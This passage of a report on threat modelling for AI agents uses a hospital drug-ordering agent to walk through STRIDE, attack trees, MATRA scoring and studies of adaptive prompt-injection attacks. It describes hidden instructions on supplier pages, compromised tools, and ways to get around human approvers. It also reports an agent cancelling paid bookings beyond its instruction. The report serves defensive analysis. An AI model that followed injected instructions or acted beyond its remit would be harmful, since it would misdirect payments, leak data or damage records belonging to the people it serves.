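6. Choose controls, such as a price limit, and work out which attacks would still succeed.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a vocabulary for the third step. It sorts attackers' goals by whether they damage the availability of a system, the integrity of its output or the privacy of its data, and adds misuse for generative AI. An attacker may have access to the training data, the source code or the inputs that a finished model receives, or may only be able to send queries and read the answers. An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from white-box (everything) to black-box (little or nothing). The dishonest supplier controls one input and has close to black-box knowledge.

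Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause failures without an attacker. Their scheme would cover an intruder who doubles the hospital's stock figure, but not a script that doubles it by running twice.

### Listing the attacks

STRIDE is a long-established checklist for the fourth step. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat, and analysts consider each kind for every part of their data-flow map:

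| Category | What the attacker does | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | A fraudster's page imitates an approved supplier's |
| Tampering | Alters data or software | An intruder duplicates the stock records |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can prove | A supplier denies having changed its price, and nobody kept a copy of the page |
| Information disclosure | Obtains secrets | A competitor of the supplier reads the hospital's negotiated prices |
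| Denial of service | Makes a system unavailable | A flood of requests takes the database offline |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers they should not have | A temporary worker who may only read the stock table finds a way to edit it |

In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) argue that this list does not capture attacks on AI agents well. They add a seventh category, A, which covers prompt injection, unsafe tool use, interference with an agent's reasoning, and false information planted in an agent's memory or context.

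STRIDE's six categories can be awkward to apply to a hidden instruction on a supplier's page. The supplier only edits its own page, which it is entitled to do, and the agent reads the page as its developers intended. An analyst could still call this elevation of privilege, because the supplier gains influence over the hospital's purchases. The new category may therefore be more useful as a reminder than as a correction to STRIDE's logic, since a team using the original list might not think of a web page as a way to gain privileges.

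ASTRIDE is also a program that reads a diagram of a system and lists the threats. Bandara and colleagues trained models for it on about 1,200 synthetic diagrams. In one example, a model found only a prompt injection before training, but afterwards it also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use. The evidence is limited because it consists mostly of such examples, and the training results showed signs of overfitting, in which a model partly memorises its training data.

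Public catalogues can also suggest attacks. MITRE ATLAS, a regularly updated collection of attacks on AI systems, grew out of a list that Microsoft compiled in 2020 with the research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published a top-ten list for agentic applications in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 industry experts. In *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), analysts consult such catalogues together with a diagram of their own system, because a catalogue alone cannot show which attacks a particular system is open to.

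### Microsoft's two taxonomies of agent failures

Microsoft's 2025 whitepaper *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, covers more than attacks. Of its 27 failure modes, 16 concern security, meaning a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The other 11 concern safety, which mostly means harm to users or society, such as biased treatment. The FMEA behind the taxonomy drew on interviews, code reviews and tests of existing systems.

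Some of the security failures can happen without an attacker. An administrator can give an agent the wrong permissions by mistake, and a system can lose track of where its data came from. However, none of the 27 is specifically about wrong data from a faulty component. Bryan and colleagues mention bad decisions that result from flawed information, but only in a separate list of effects. An analyst using the taxonomy for the hospital would find an entry for the effect of the doubled stock figure but not for its cause.

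The seven categories that Microsoft added in June 2026 all concern attackers:

| Added category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A tool, plugin or prompt template from outside contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims an identity or permissions that it lacks, and another agent believes it |
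| Visual attack | An image or screen contains instructions that people would not notice |
| Contamination of a session | Data planted early in a session biases the agent's later steps |
| Abuse of MCP or plugins | A tool's description contains harmful instructions, or one server overrides another |
| Disclosure of capabilities | The agent reveals its tools, prompts or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan |

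In the simulated attacks that led to these additions, testers succeeded most consistently at getting around human approval. They wore people down with repeated requests, or divided a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. So if the hospital requires a pharmacist to approve every order, it should not assume that the pharmacist will catch a bad one. Microsoft gives the success rates of such attacks only in phrases such as "very high frequency", so readers cannot compare them with rates from other tests.

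### An attack tree for the hospital

An attack tree shows what an attacker would have to achieve to reach a goal. Schneier described the technique in 1999. Analysts write the attacker's goal at the top and break it down into smaller steps, noting which steps are alternatives and which the attacker needs together. Suppose a fraudster wants the hospital to pay for drugs that will never arrive:

- Goal: the hospital pays the fraudster. Either branch is enough.
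  - Through a supplier page. The fraudster needs all three steps.
    1. The agent reads the fraudster's page and follows a hidden instruction.
    2. The agent adds the fraudster to the hospital's list of suppliers.
    3. The agent places and pays for an order.
  - Through a compromised tool. The fraudster needs all three steps.
    1. The fraudster takes over the agent's price-comparison tool and makes it recommend the fraudster.
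    2. The agent adds the fraudster to the hospital's list of suppliers.
    3. The agent places and pays for an order.

Suppose the hospital takes away the agent's permission to add suppliers and gives that job to a clerk in the finance department. If the ordering tool accepts only listed suppliers, both branches stop at the second step, however persuasive the page or the tool is. The hospital can conclude this without knowing how often its agent follows hidden instructions.

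The fraudster could still try to deceive the clerk. If the ordering tool can send payments, the fraudster could also take over the tool and redirect them without involving the agent. To prevent this, the hospital would have to check payments in a separate system.

Limiting permissions also does little against an attacker who wants to cause a shortage. The attacker could use hidden text on a supplier's page to tell the agent that a delivery is already on its way. The attack succeeds if the agent then orders nothing, which requires no permission. An alarm that goes off when stock is low and no order exists would be a better control, as long as it gets its stock and order data from somewhere other than the agent.

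### Scoring attack trees with MATRA

MATRA, short for Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment, is a method for scoring trees like this one. Van hamme and colleagues based it on NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment. It has four stages:

1. Analysts draw the system's data flows and list its assets.
2. The system's owner rates how harmful it would be for each asset to lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability.
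3. The analysts build an attack tree for each serious outcome.
4. They rate the likelihood of every route as low, moderate or high. The rating depends on whether the attacker has enough skill for the route and on how well existing controls would block it.

An attacker usually has to achieve several objectives, such as taking control of the agent and then getting data out. They can choose the easiest route to each objective but have to achieve them all. If $R_o$ is the set of routes to objective $o$, and $L_r$ is the likelihood of route $r$, the likelihood of the whole attack is

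$$L = \min_{o}\ \max_{r \in R_o} L_r.$$

The risk score is this likelihood times the harm, where low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3. In the hospital's tree, removing the agent's permission to add suppliers makes one objective unlikely, so the likelihood of the whole attack falls from high to low. If the hospital rates the loss of money as moderate harm, the risk score falls from 6 to 2.

Van hamme and colleagues tried the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In their scenario, a developer who runs an online booking platform lets the agent run commands, query the customer database and answer support emails. These are some of the results:

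| Outcome | Source | Risk by default | Controls | Risk with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records leak | Malicious customer | 9 | Sandbox | 9 |
| Customer records leak | Malicious customer | 9 | Sandbox, limits on email recipients, removal of encoded data from links | 3 |
| Heavy queries take the platform down | Competitor | 9 | Limits on queries | 3 |
| The agent wrongly cancels bookings | No attacker | 6 | Read-only access to the database | 3 |

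The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access. The sandbox did not reduce the risk of a leak because the agent's email and chat tools ran outside it. The other two controls did, by closing the remaining routes by which data could leave. Even with all three controls, the likelihood of an attacker taking control of the agent stayed high, because the attack arrives in a support email and the agent's job is to read support emails.

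The wrongly cancelled bookings are an accident. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and it cancels paid ones as well. Read-only access would prevent this, but the agent could not then cancel any bookings. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm changes to the database, which would let the agent continue this work. For accidents, MATRA replaces the attacker's skill with an estimate of how likely the mistake is to happen by itself. Analysts could assess a doubled stock figure in the same way, although the worked example is an error by the language model.

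All these scores are expert judgements, and Van hamme and colleagues say that data from simulated attacks could improve them. Taking a minimum and a maximum requires only the order of the ratings, but multiplying by harm treats the ratings as measured quantities, which is also the problem with FMEA's risk priority number. A drop in the score from 9 to 3 therefore does not mean that two thirds of the risk has gone. The formula also gives ten moderate routes to an objective the same likelihood as one, so the researchers advise also looking at the number of open routes.

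### Attackers who adapt

To rate a control, a team needs to know how often it stops attacks. Many tests use attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. These tests therefore cover only a few of the inputs an attacker could choose.

Attacks developed for a specific model can succeed far more often than existing ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces with attacks included. The best of the included attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of those succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks that the testers had not used in developing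 it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to let almost no attacks succeed. Some protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's limits. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. Their automatic methods repeatedly propose an attack, score the result and use the score to improve the next proposal. Against most of the defences, more than 90 per cent of attacks succeeded.

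Two of the defences work through the prompt. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. As few as 1 per cent of fixed attacks succeeded against these defences, but more than 95 per cent of adaptive attacks did. Against a model trained to resist examples of attacks, the success rate was 2 per cent for fixed attacks and 96 per cent for adaptive ones.

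Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. A defence called MELON reruns the model without the user's request and checks for the same tool calls, which would suggest that an injected instruction caused them. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95 per cent when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. On a selected set of cases, human participants collectively beat the defences every time, while an automatic search did so 69 per cent of the time.

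The attacker's effort also affects the result. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped every fixed attack on agents that used GPT-4o mini, but 28 per cent of attacks succeeded when a program adapted them using a few queries. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71 per cent against the same filter, but the models and tasks differed, so effort may explain only part of the gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of up to 50 per cent against a group of defences that includes PIGuard and MELON. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the 40 test cases were chosen for their vulnerability.

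An adaptive attack that fails may show only that the attack was poor. *RAISED* (2026) presents a way of training models to resist prompt injection, and tests it and other defences with an adaptive attack program. In most set-ups the program never received any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence that its defence works, and it limits its claims to fixed attacks.

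### Results on newer models

Newer models resist indirect prompt injection much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once. By autumn 2026, attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

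These low rates depend heavily on who is attacking. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and their best attempts. The goal in each of 100 scenarios was to make the target call a tool that had nothing to do with the user's request. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted the first 150 attempts:

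| Target | Attackers use Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attackers use Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 |

Testing Gemini 4 Argon only against the weaker attackers would have produced a perfect score. Against the stronger attackers, with up to 320 attempts, it resisted in only 66 per cent of scenarios.

The experiment probably makes the models look more vulnerable than they would be in use. Most of the tool calls were harmless, and a model might be more suspicious of a harmful one. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models. When they left these protections on and tested Gemini 3.6 Flash in a different set of 80 scenarios, a weaker version of the attack succeeded in 6 of them within 25 attempts.

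The reported rate can vary widely even for a single model. In the public competition, 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for an automatic adaptive attacker in coding tasks, which succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt and 63 per cent of the time with a hundred. Before using any of these numbers in a threat model, the hospital would have to decide how skilled its attackers are and how often they can try.

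### Do laboratory attackers resemble real ones?

Critics have long objected that researchers study attackers who would be rare in practice. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it is unclear how the standard academic threat model, which grew out of attacks on image classifiers, applies to deployed systems. Many of the 15 practitioners interviewed for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) described whole pipelines, sometimes with several uses of machine learning, whereas researchers had concentrated on single models.

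*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines published attacks that supposedly took place under real conditions. Some would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted, and the defender could have largely prevented others with ordinary measures outside machine learning. Still others would have required the attacker to ignore an easier method. The hospital's fraudster, for example, might do better to send the accounts department a fake invoice than to write hidden instructions for an agent.

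The objection is weaker for prompt injection than for the attacks on image classifiers that led to much of it. An agent that handles email or reads web pages takes in text from strangers as part of its normal work, so an attacker needs no special access. Assumptions about what the attacker knows are more doubtful. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers would usually know less, and that their results do not show how often attacks happen. They also tested only attacks that work in a single turn, so an attacker who influenced an agent over several exchanges might do better.

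*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training method. Some of that knowledge is easy to get. Microsoft's testers could often learn about an agent's tools or design just by asking it. Nasr and colleagues also assume a well-informed attacker because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. Their results are therefore better evidence about what a determined attacker could do than about the attackers that a particular organisation will face.

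Tests on agents in commercial use could narrow the gap. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, has also organised a three-week public contest with prizes for prompt injections that work on such agents.

The hospital's dishonest supplier has much less opportunity to experiment than a laboratory attacker. It can change its page and wait to see whether an order arrives. If the hospital orders 300 units at a time, it orders every 15 days, so 150 attempts would take more than six years. But the supplier could practise on its own agent running the same model. CAISI found that attacks developed in one simulated workplace also succeeded in three others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models in the competition were especially likely to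 work on weaker ones. The supplier might therefore need only a few attempts on the hospital itself.

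## Why can a single probability not describe both kinds of risk?

Suppose the hospital's import script restarts, and doubles the stock figure, on one night in a hundred. The hospital can plan around this rate. If it adds a check that deletes duplicate rows, shortages from this cause will stop, and no other part of the system will fail more often as a result. An intruder who wants a shortage would instead look for another way to falsify the figure, such as editing the count in a single row. The chance that the intruder uses any one method therefore depends on how well the hospital has guarded against the others.

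FMEA's occurrence rating suits the script because a team can estimate the rating from past restarts. Past frequency is a poor guide to what the intruder will do. Even if nobody has ever edited a row by hand, that may be only because copying rows was easier.

### What 300 clean tests can rule out

Suppose the hospital tests its agent on 300 randomly chosen supplier pages, and the agent never places a bad order. If the agent fails on a share $p$ of such pages, the chance of 300 clean runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. This equals 5 per cent when $p$ is about 1 per cent, so the hospital can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent. (As a rule of thumb, $n$ clean trials give a bound of $3/n$.)

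Now suppose that the true rate is 1 per cent and that a dishonest supplier can make 300 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

An agent could therefore pass every test and still have a weakness that an attacker would almost certainly find in the same number of tries.

Accidents would also have a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one bad order over 300 ordinary purchases, but the hospital would expect only about three and could budget for them. A supplier that notices which page worked can reuse it, and its success rate could then be far above 1 per cent. The supplier's attempts may also not be independent. It would do worse than the calculation suggests if it posted nearly the same text 300 times, and better if it learned from each failure.

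The bound also applies only to pages like those in the test. If no page in the sample contained hidden instructions, the 300 clean runs are no evidence about how the agent handles such instructions.

Confirming that a failure rate is low takes many trials even without an attacker. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that it takes at least $1/\epsilon$ random trials to become confident that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$. A company that wanted to show that its cars cause less than one crash per 100 million miles would have to drive them at least that far.

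They found failures much faster by choosing the starting conditions for each test. They trained a model on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of an agent to predict which starting conditions would cause failures. A simulated humanoid typically fell once in 110,000 episodes with random starting conditions, but it took 33 episodes to find a fall with chosen ones. In simulated driving, the number of episodes needed to find a crash dropped from 1,000 to 5.

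Chosen tests can also help estimate an ordinary failure rate. If testers use a difficult starting condition ten times as often as it occurs naturally, they can count each failure there as a tenth of a failure. With this correction, called importance sampling, Uesato and colleagues needed 34 times fewer episodes to estimate how often the humanoid falls. The correction works only if the testers know how often each condition occurs naturally. A supplier's hidden instruction has no natural frequency to correct to, because the supplier decides how often it appears.

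### Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a single refusal does not show that it will always refuse. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next piece of text. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

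Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is slow, so they also used importance sampling:

1. They compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and used the difference to make an altered version that gives harmful answers more often.
2. They drew answers from the altered version and had another model judge which were harmful.
3. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered version.

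This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 answers. Random sampling would usually produce no harmful answer in 500 tries.

The estimates depended heavily on wording. Another model rephrased each request in 25 ways that kept the meaning and were not designed to defeat the tested model's safeguards. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.00000013 with the original wording and 0.28 with the most effective rephrasing. On average, getting a harmful answer would take nearly 8 million attempts with the original wording and about four with that rephrasing.

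Angell and colleagues then forecast the worst case among requests that they had not yet examined. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of requests for which the probability of harm is at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

The forecasts used an estimate of $F$ from 30 per cent of the reworded requests, and they matched the other 70 per cent well. Both groups came from a random split of one collection, so the new requests resembled the old ones. Drawing requests at random in this way is a reasonable model of many ordinary users. But the forecast could be far too low for an attacker, who searches for effective wordings rather than drawing at random from the same collection.

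The method also needs access to a model's weights, so the hospital could not apply it to a commercial model that it reaches over the internet. Angell and colleagues tested fairly small models answering single requests and left reasoning models and longer conversations for later work.

### Strengthening one of two routes

Suppose bad information can reach the hospital's agent through supplier pages, where it causes a bad order 50 per cent of the time, or through delivery emails, where it causes one 20 per cent of the time. If accidental errors arrive equally often by both routes, 35 per cent of them cause a bad order. The hospital then improves how its agent reads web pages, and the rate for supplier pages drops to 10 per cent.

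| | Pages | Emails | Average, for accidents | Maximum, for an attacker who can choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| After | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

Making pages safer reduces the risk from both accidents and attacks until pages are as safe as emails. Reducing the risk from pages further, from 0.2 to 0.1, prevents more accidents but doesn't affect an attacker who has switched to email. A hospital that also used the new average of 0.15 for attacks would underestimate their risk, which is still 0.2.

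The best way to spend a limited budget can therefore differ between accidents and attacks. Suppose the hospital could have spent the same money to reduce the risk to 0.18 for pages and 0.15 for emails. The average would be 0.165, which is slightly worse against accidents, but an attacker would succeed 18 per cent of the time instead of 20. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) derives a general version of this result for a defender with several sites. The defender should concentrate resources where they do the most good if the threat is chance, but spread them to protect the most vulnerable sites if it is an adversary. Both policies differ from the common practice of dividing resources in proportion.

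Governments face this choice when they prepare for both natural disasters and terrorism. Zhuang and Bier (2007) observe that the "all-hazards" approach, which looks for measures that work in any emergency, does not explicitly consider how terrorists would respond. Their proposed model balances protection against disasters and terrorism, and lets the attacker's effort depend on the defences.

Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, argue that risk analysis and the analysis of adversaries need different mathematics even when they start from the same list of scenarios. Risk analysis adds up losses weighted by probability, while analysis of adversaries looks for the largest loss that is possible. In one of their examples, a community can afford one upgrade to its power grid, and each upgrade prevents one kind of blackout:

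| Blackout that the upgrade prevents | Expected loss (MWh) | Chance of losing 20 MWh or more | Largest possible loss (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 5.1% | 1,000 |
| Moderate: 10% chance, 15 MWh lost | **2.0** | 5.1% | 1,000 |
| Large: 5% chance, 20 MWh lost | 2.5 | **0.1%** | 1,000 |
| Severe: 0.1% chance, 1,000 MWh lost | 2.5 | 5.0% | **20** |

Each measure favours a different upgrade. An engineer who considers only accidents would have to choose between the first two measures, while someone worried about sabotage would choose the third.

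The largest possible loss is also an imperfect measure of attacks, because it ignores how hard an attack would be, so a single far-fetched scenario can decide the result. Analysts usually deal with this by limiting how many components an attacker can disable at once. But Eisenberg and Alderson note that slightly changing the limit can produce a completely different list of critical components.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

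One way to give attacks a probability is to multiply three numbers: the threat (how likely an attack is), the vulnerability (how likely it is to succeed) and the consequence (how much harm it would do). FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency-management agency, describes this approach as widely used.

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticised the formula as a basis for protecting US infrastructure from terrorists. Cox objected that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the resulting risks cannot simply be added together, and that a list of scores does not show how best to divide a budget. The formula also ignores correlations between its terms.

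Ignoring a correlation between threat and vulnerability can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the hospital's agent is easy to hijack on 10 per cent of days, just after software updates, and someone attacks it on 10 per cent of days. Multiplying threat by vulnerability gives a 1 per cent chance of a successful attack on any day. But if attackers wait for the updates, all their attacks succeed and the chance is 10 per cent. Now suppose a second, equally harmful attack has a threat and a vulnerability of 20 per cent each, and the two are independent. Its chance of success on any day is 4 per cent. Multiplying would rank the second attack higher, even though the first is more than twice as likely to succeed.

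The formula gives the correct product in this example if vulnerability means the chance that an attack succeeds given that it occurs, which here is 100 per cent. However, Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that this chance depends on how attackers decide when to act. Patient attackers wait for better conditions and succeed more often, so the analyst would need to know how patient they are to estimate this chance.

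Ezell and colleagues defended expected consequences, such as the expected number of deaths, as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Calculating these requires probabilities of attack. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural or engineered systems. Brown and Cox replied that attackers can react to the estimate itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will be prepared for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. The attacker chooses the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely never happen. If the attacker instead trusts the experts and tries whichever attack they think most likely to succeed, any ranking will come true.

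Keeping the estimates secret would not fully solve the problem, since attackers may know things that the defender does not. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B 60 per cent, and an undefended success kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which reduces the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which reduces them to 200,000 at either. B looks like the attacker's better option, so the obvious choice is to protect B. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack will work. The expected number of deaths follows from their figures:

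| What the attacker can find out | Protect B heavily | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work (choosing A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know which row applies can choose the defence whose worst case is least bad, which here means protecting both targets. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation. However, if the attacker can find out nothing useful, it results in twice as many expected deaths as protecting B.

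Ezell and a co-author replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that small invented examples do not show that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample shows only that the formula can mislead, not how often it does. The complaint that nobody had shown the alternatives to work at full scale is also fair.

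Cox proposed replacing the threat estimate with a model of the attacker's decision. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least harm. This requires assumptions about the attacker's goals and abilities, which may also be wrong, but the model at least allows for an attacker who changes plans. *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) applies Cox's argument to computer security, where an attacker who thinks one organisation is well prepared can move on to another.

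### How large a disturbance has to be

Inputs that arise by chance and inputs chosen by an attacker can have very different effects, even if the attacker never reacts to a defence. For example, a linear classifier receives $d$ numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, as a vector $x$. It calculates $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and gives one answer if the result is positive and another if it is negative. Its decision boundary, where $f(x) = 0$, is flat.

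Start with an image $x_0$ for which $f(x_0)$ is positive. Adding a disturbance $r$ changes the result by $w \cdot r$, so the answer changes when $w \cdot r$ reaches $-f(x_0)$. An attacker can achieve this with the smallest disturbance by pointing $r$ directly against $w$. Its length is then

$$D = \frac{f(x_0)}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

which is the distance from the image to the boundary.

A random disturbance mostly points in directions that do not matter. Let $v$ be a random direction of length 1, and let $c$ be its component along $w$. Moving a distance $t$ along $v$ takes the image only $t|c|$ closer to the boundary (or further away, if $v$ points the wrong way). To reach the boundary, $t$ has to be $D/|c|$. The squares of the $d$ components of $v$ add up to 1, and no direction is special, so on average each square is $1/d$. The typical size of $c$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, and

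$$t \approx \sqrt{d}\, D.$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so $d$ is 150,528 and its square root is about 388. A random disturbance typically has to be hundreds of times as large as the attacker's to change the answer.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the same relationship holds approximately for other classifiers if their decision boundaries are smooth and curve only slightly. They also showed that an attacker who can use only $m$ randomly chosen directions, but can pick the best combination of them, needs a disturbance about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the smallest possible one. With 1 per cent of the directions, this factor is only 10, so even limited control over an image gives an attacker most of the advantage.

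They tested the second result on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. When the attacker could use between a hundredth and a quarter of the directions, the average disturbance was within 10 per cent of the prediction. Cross-sections of the boundaries looked nearly flat, except where the boundaries of several classes met.

The size of the advantage depends on how many numbers an attacker can adjust. The hospital's stock figure is a single number, so $d$ is 1 and the factor disappears, which means an intruder has to change the figure by as much as a bug does. The result does not apply directly to supplier pages, because words do not change by small continuous amounts.

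### What errors under noise reveal about attacks

The same geometry supports an argument for treating the two problems together. Suppose a failing camera adds random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to every brightness value. For a linear classifier, only the noise along $w$ matters, and its standard deviation is also $\sigma$. The share of noisy images that the classifier gets wrong is therefore $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rearranging gives

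$$D = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

A tester who measures errors under noise can thus calculate how small a disturbance an attacker would need.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example with small images of 3,072 values. If the noise has $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical noisy image is 5.54 from the original. An error rate of 1 per cent then implies an error only 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer. They tested several neural networks on two sets of images and found that the nearest errors were mostly about where a linear model would put them. Adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that fool a classifier, were therefore no closer than the errors under noise would suggest.

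Any classifier that makes mistakes on noisy versions of an image must also have errors close to many of those versions. By a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier gets 1 per cent of the noisy versions wrong at this noise level, at least half of all the noisy versions lie within 0.23 of an error. The theorem does not guarantee an error close to the original, clean image.

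Ford and colleagues also found that training against attacks made networks more resistant to noise, and that training on noise gave some protection against attacks. Several defences that other researchers had already broken did not improve performance under noise. Testing under noise is much easier than searching for the best attack, and it could expose some bad defences.

Resistance to attacks and resistance to accidental corruption do not always improve together. A network trained against attacks recognised 55 per cent of images with severely altered contrast, compared with 86 per cent for an ordinary network. Fog caused a similar problem. A network for reading handwritten digits became more resistant to small attacks but no better at handling noise. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) also links attacks to input faults, and proposes measuring how much information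 a model still transmits as attacks get stronger.

These results show that faults and attacks can cause errors through the same weakness, but the probability of an error can differ. In the example from Ford and colleagues, random noise causes an error 1 per cent of the time, while an attacker who knows the classifier and can move the image by 0.23 in any direction causes one every time.

### One score for corrupted and adversarial inputs

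A company choosing a vision system for a car still has to compare models that differ in both respects. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, define a single score for this purpose, the average loss over all inputs $x$ and disturbances $\delta$:

$$\rho = \int\!\!\int L\big(f(x + \delta)\big)\, dP_x(\delta)\, dP(x).$$

Here $L$ is the harm that follows from the model's output, $P$ describes the images the car will encounter, and $P_x$ describes the disturbances to each image. The disturbances can include rain, a faulty sensor and deliberate attacks, each weighted by its likelihood. In one example, the car drives in a city with regular fog and rain, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone has altered a street sign to fool it.

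The company has to supply the 0.1 per cent itself, and its choice of model may depend on that figure. Suppose model A misreads 5 per cent of signs in bad weather and 90 per cent of signs that someone has altered, while model B misreads 6 and 10 per cent. If all the other signs are seen in bad weather and every mistake is equally harmful, A has the better score if people alter fewer than about 1.2 per cent of signs, and B does if they alter more. The likelihood that a sign has been altered may also depend on the choice of model, since people who want to cause crashes have more reason to alter signs if they know that the cars use model A.

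Alongside the total, Schwerdtner and colleagues keep a separate score for each kind of disturbance. They used such scores to compare 20 image classifiers under sensor problems, random noise, weather and three methods of attack. With the separate scores, the company could calculate the 1.2 per cent threshold and ask whether attacks might plausibly exceed it, without settling on an exact figure.

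## Do the same safeguards work against both, and can the two be told apart in operation?

The hospital has to choose its safeguards before it knows whether the next bad stock figure will come from a fault or an attacker. Some safeguards help with both, and some help with one while making the other worse:

| Safeguard | Effect on faults | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Range check, such as rejecting a stock figure larger than the shelves can hold | Catches wild errors | Forces the attacker to choose a plausible figure |
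| Least privilege, or giving the agent only the permissions it needs | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
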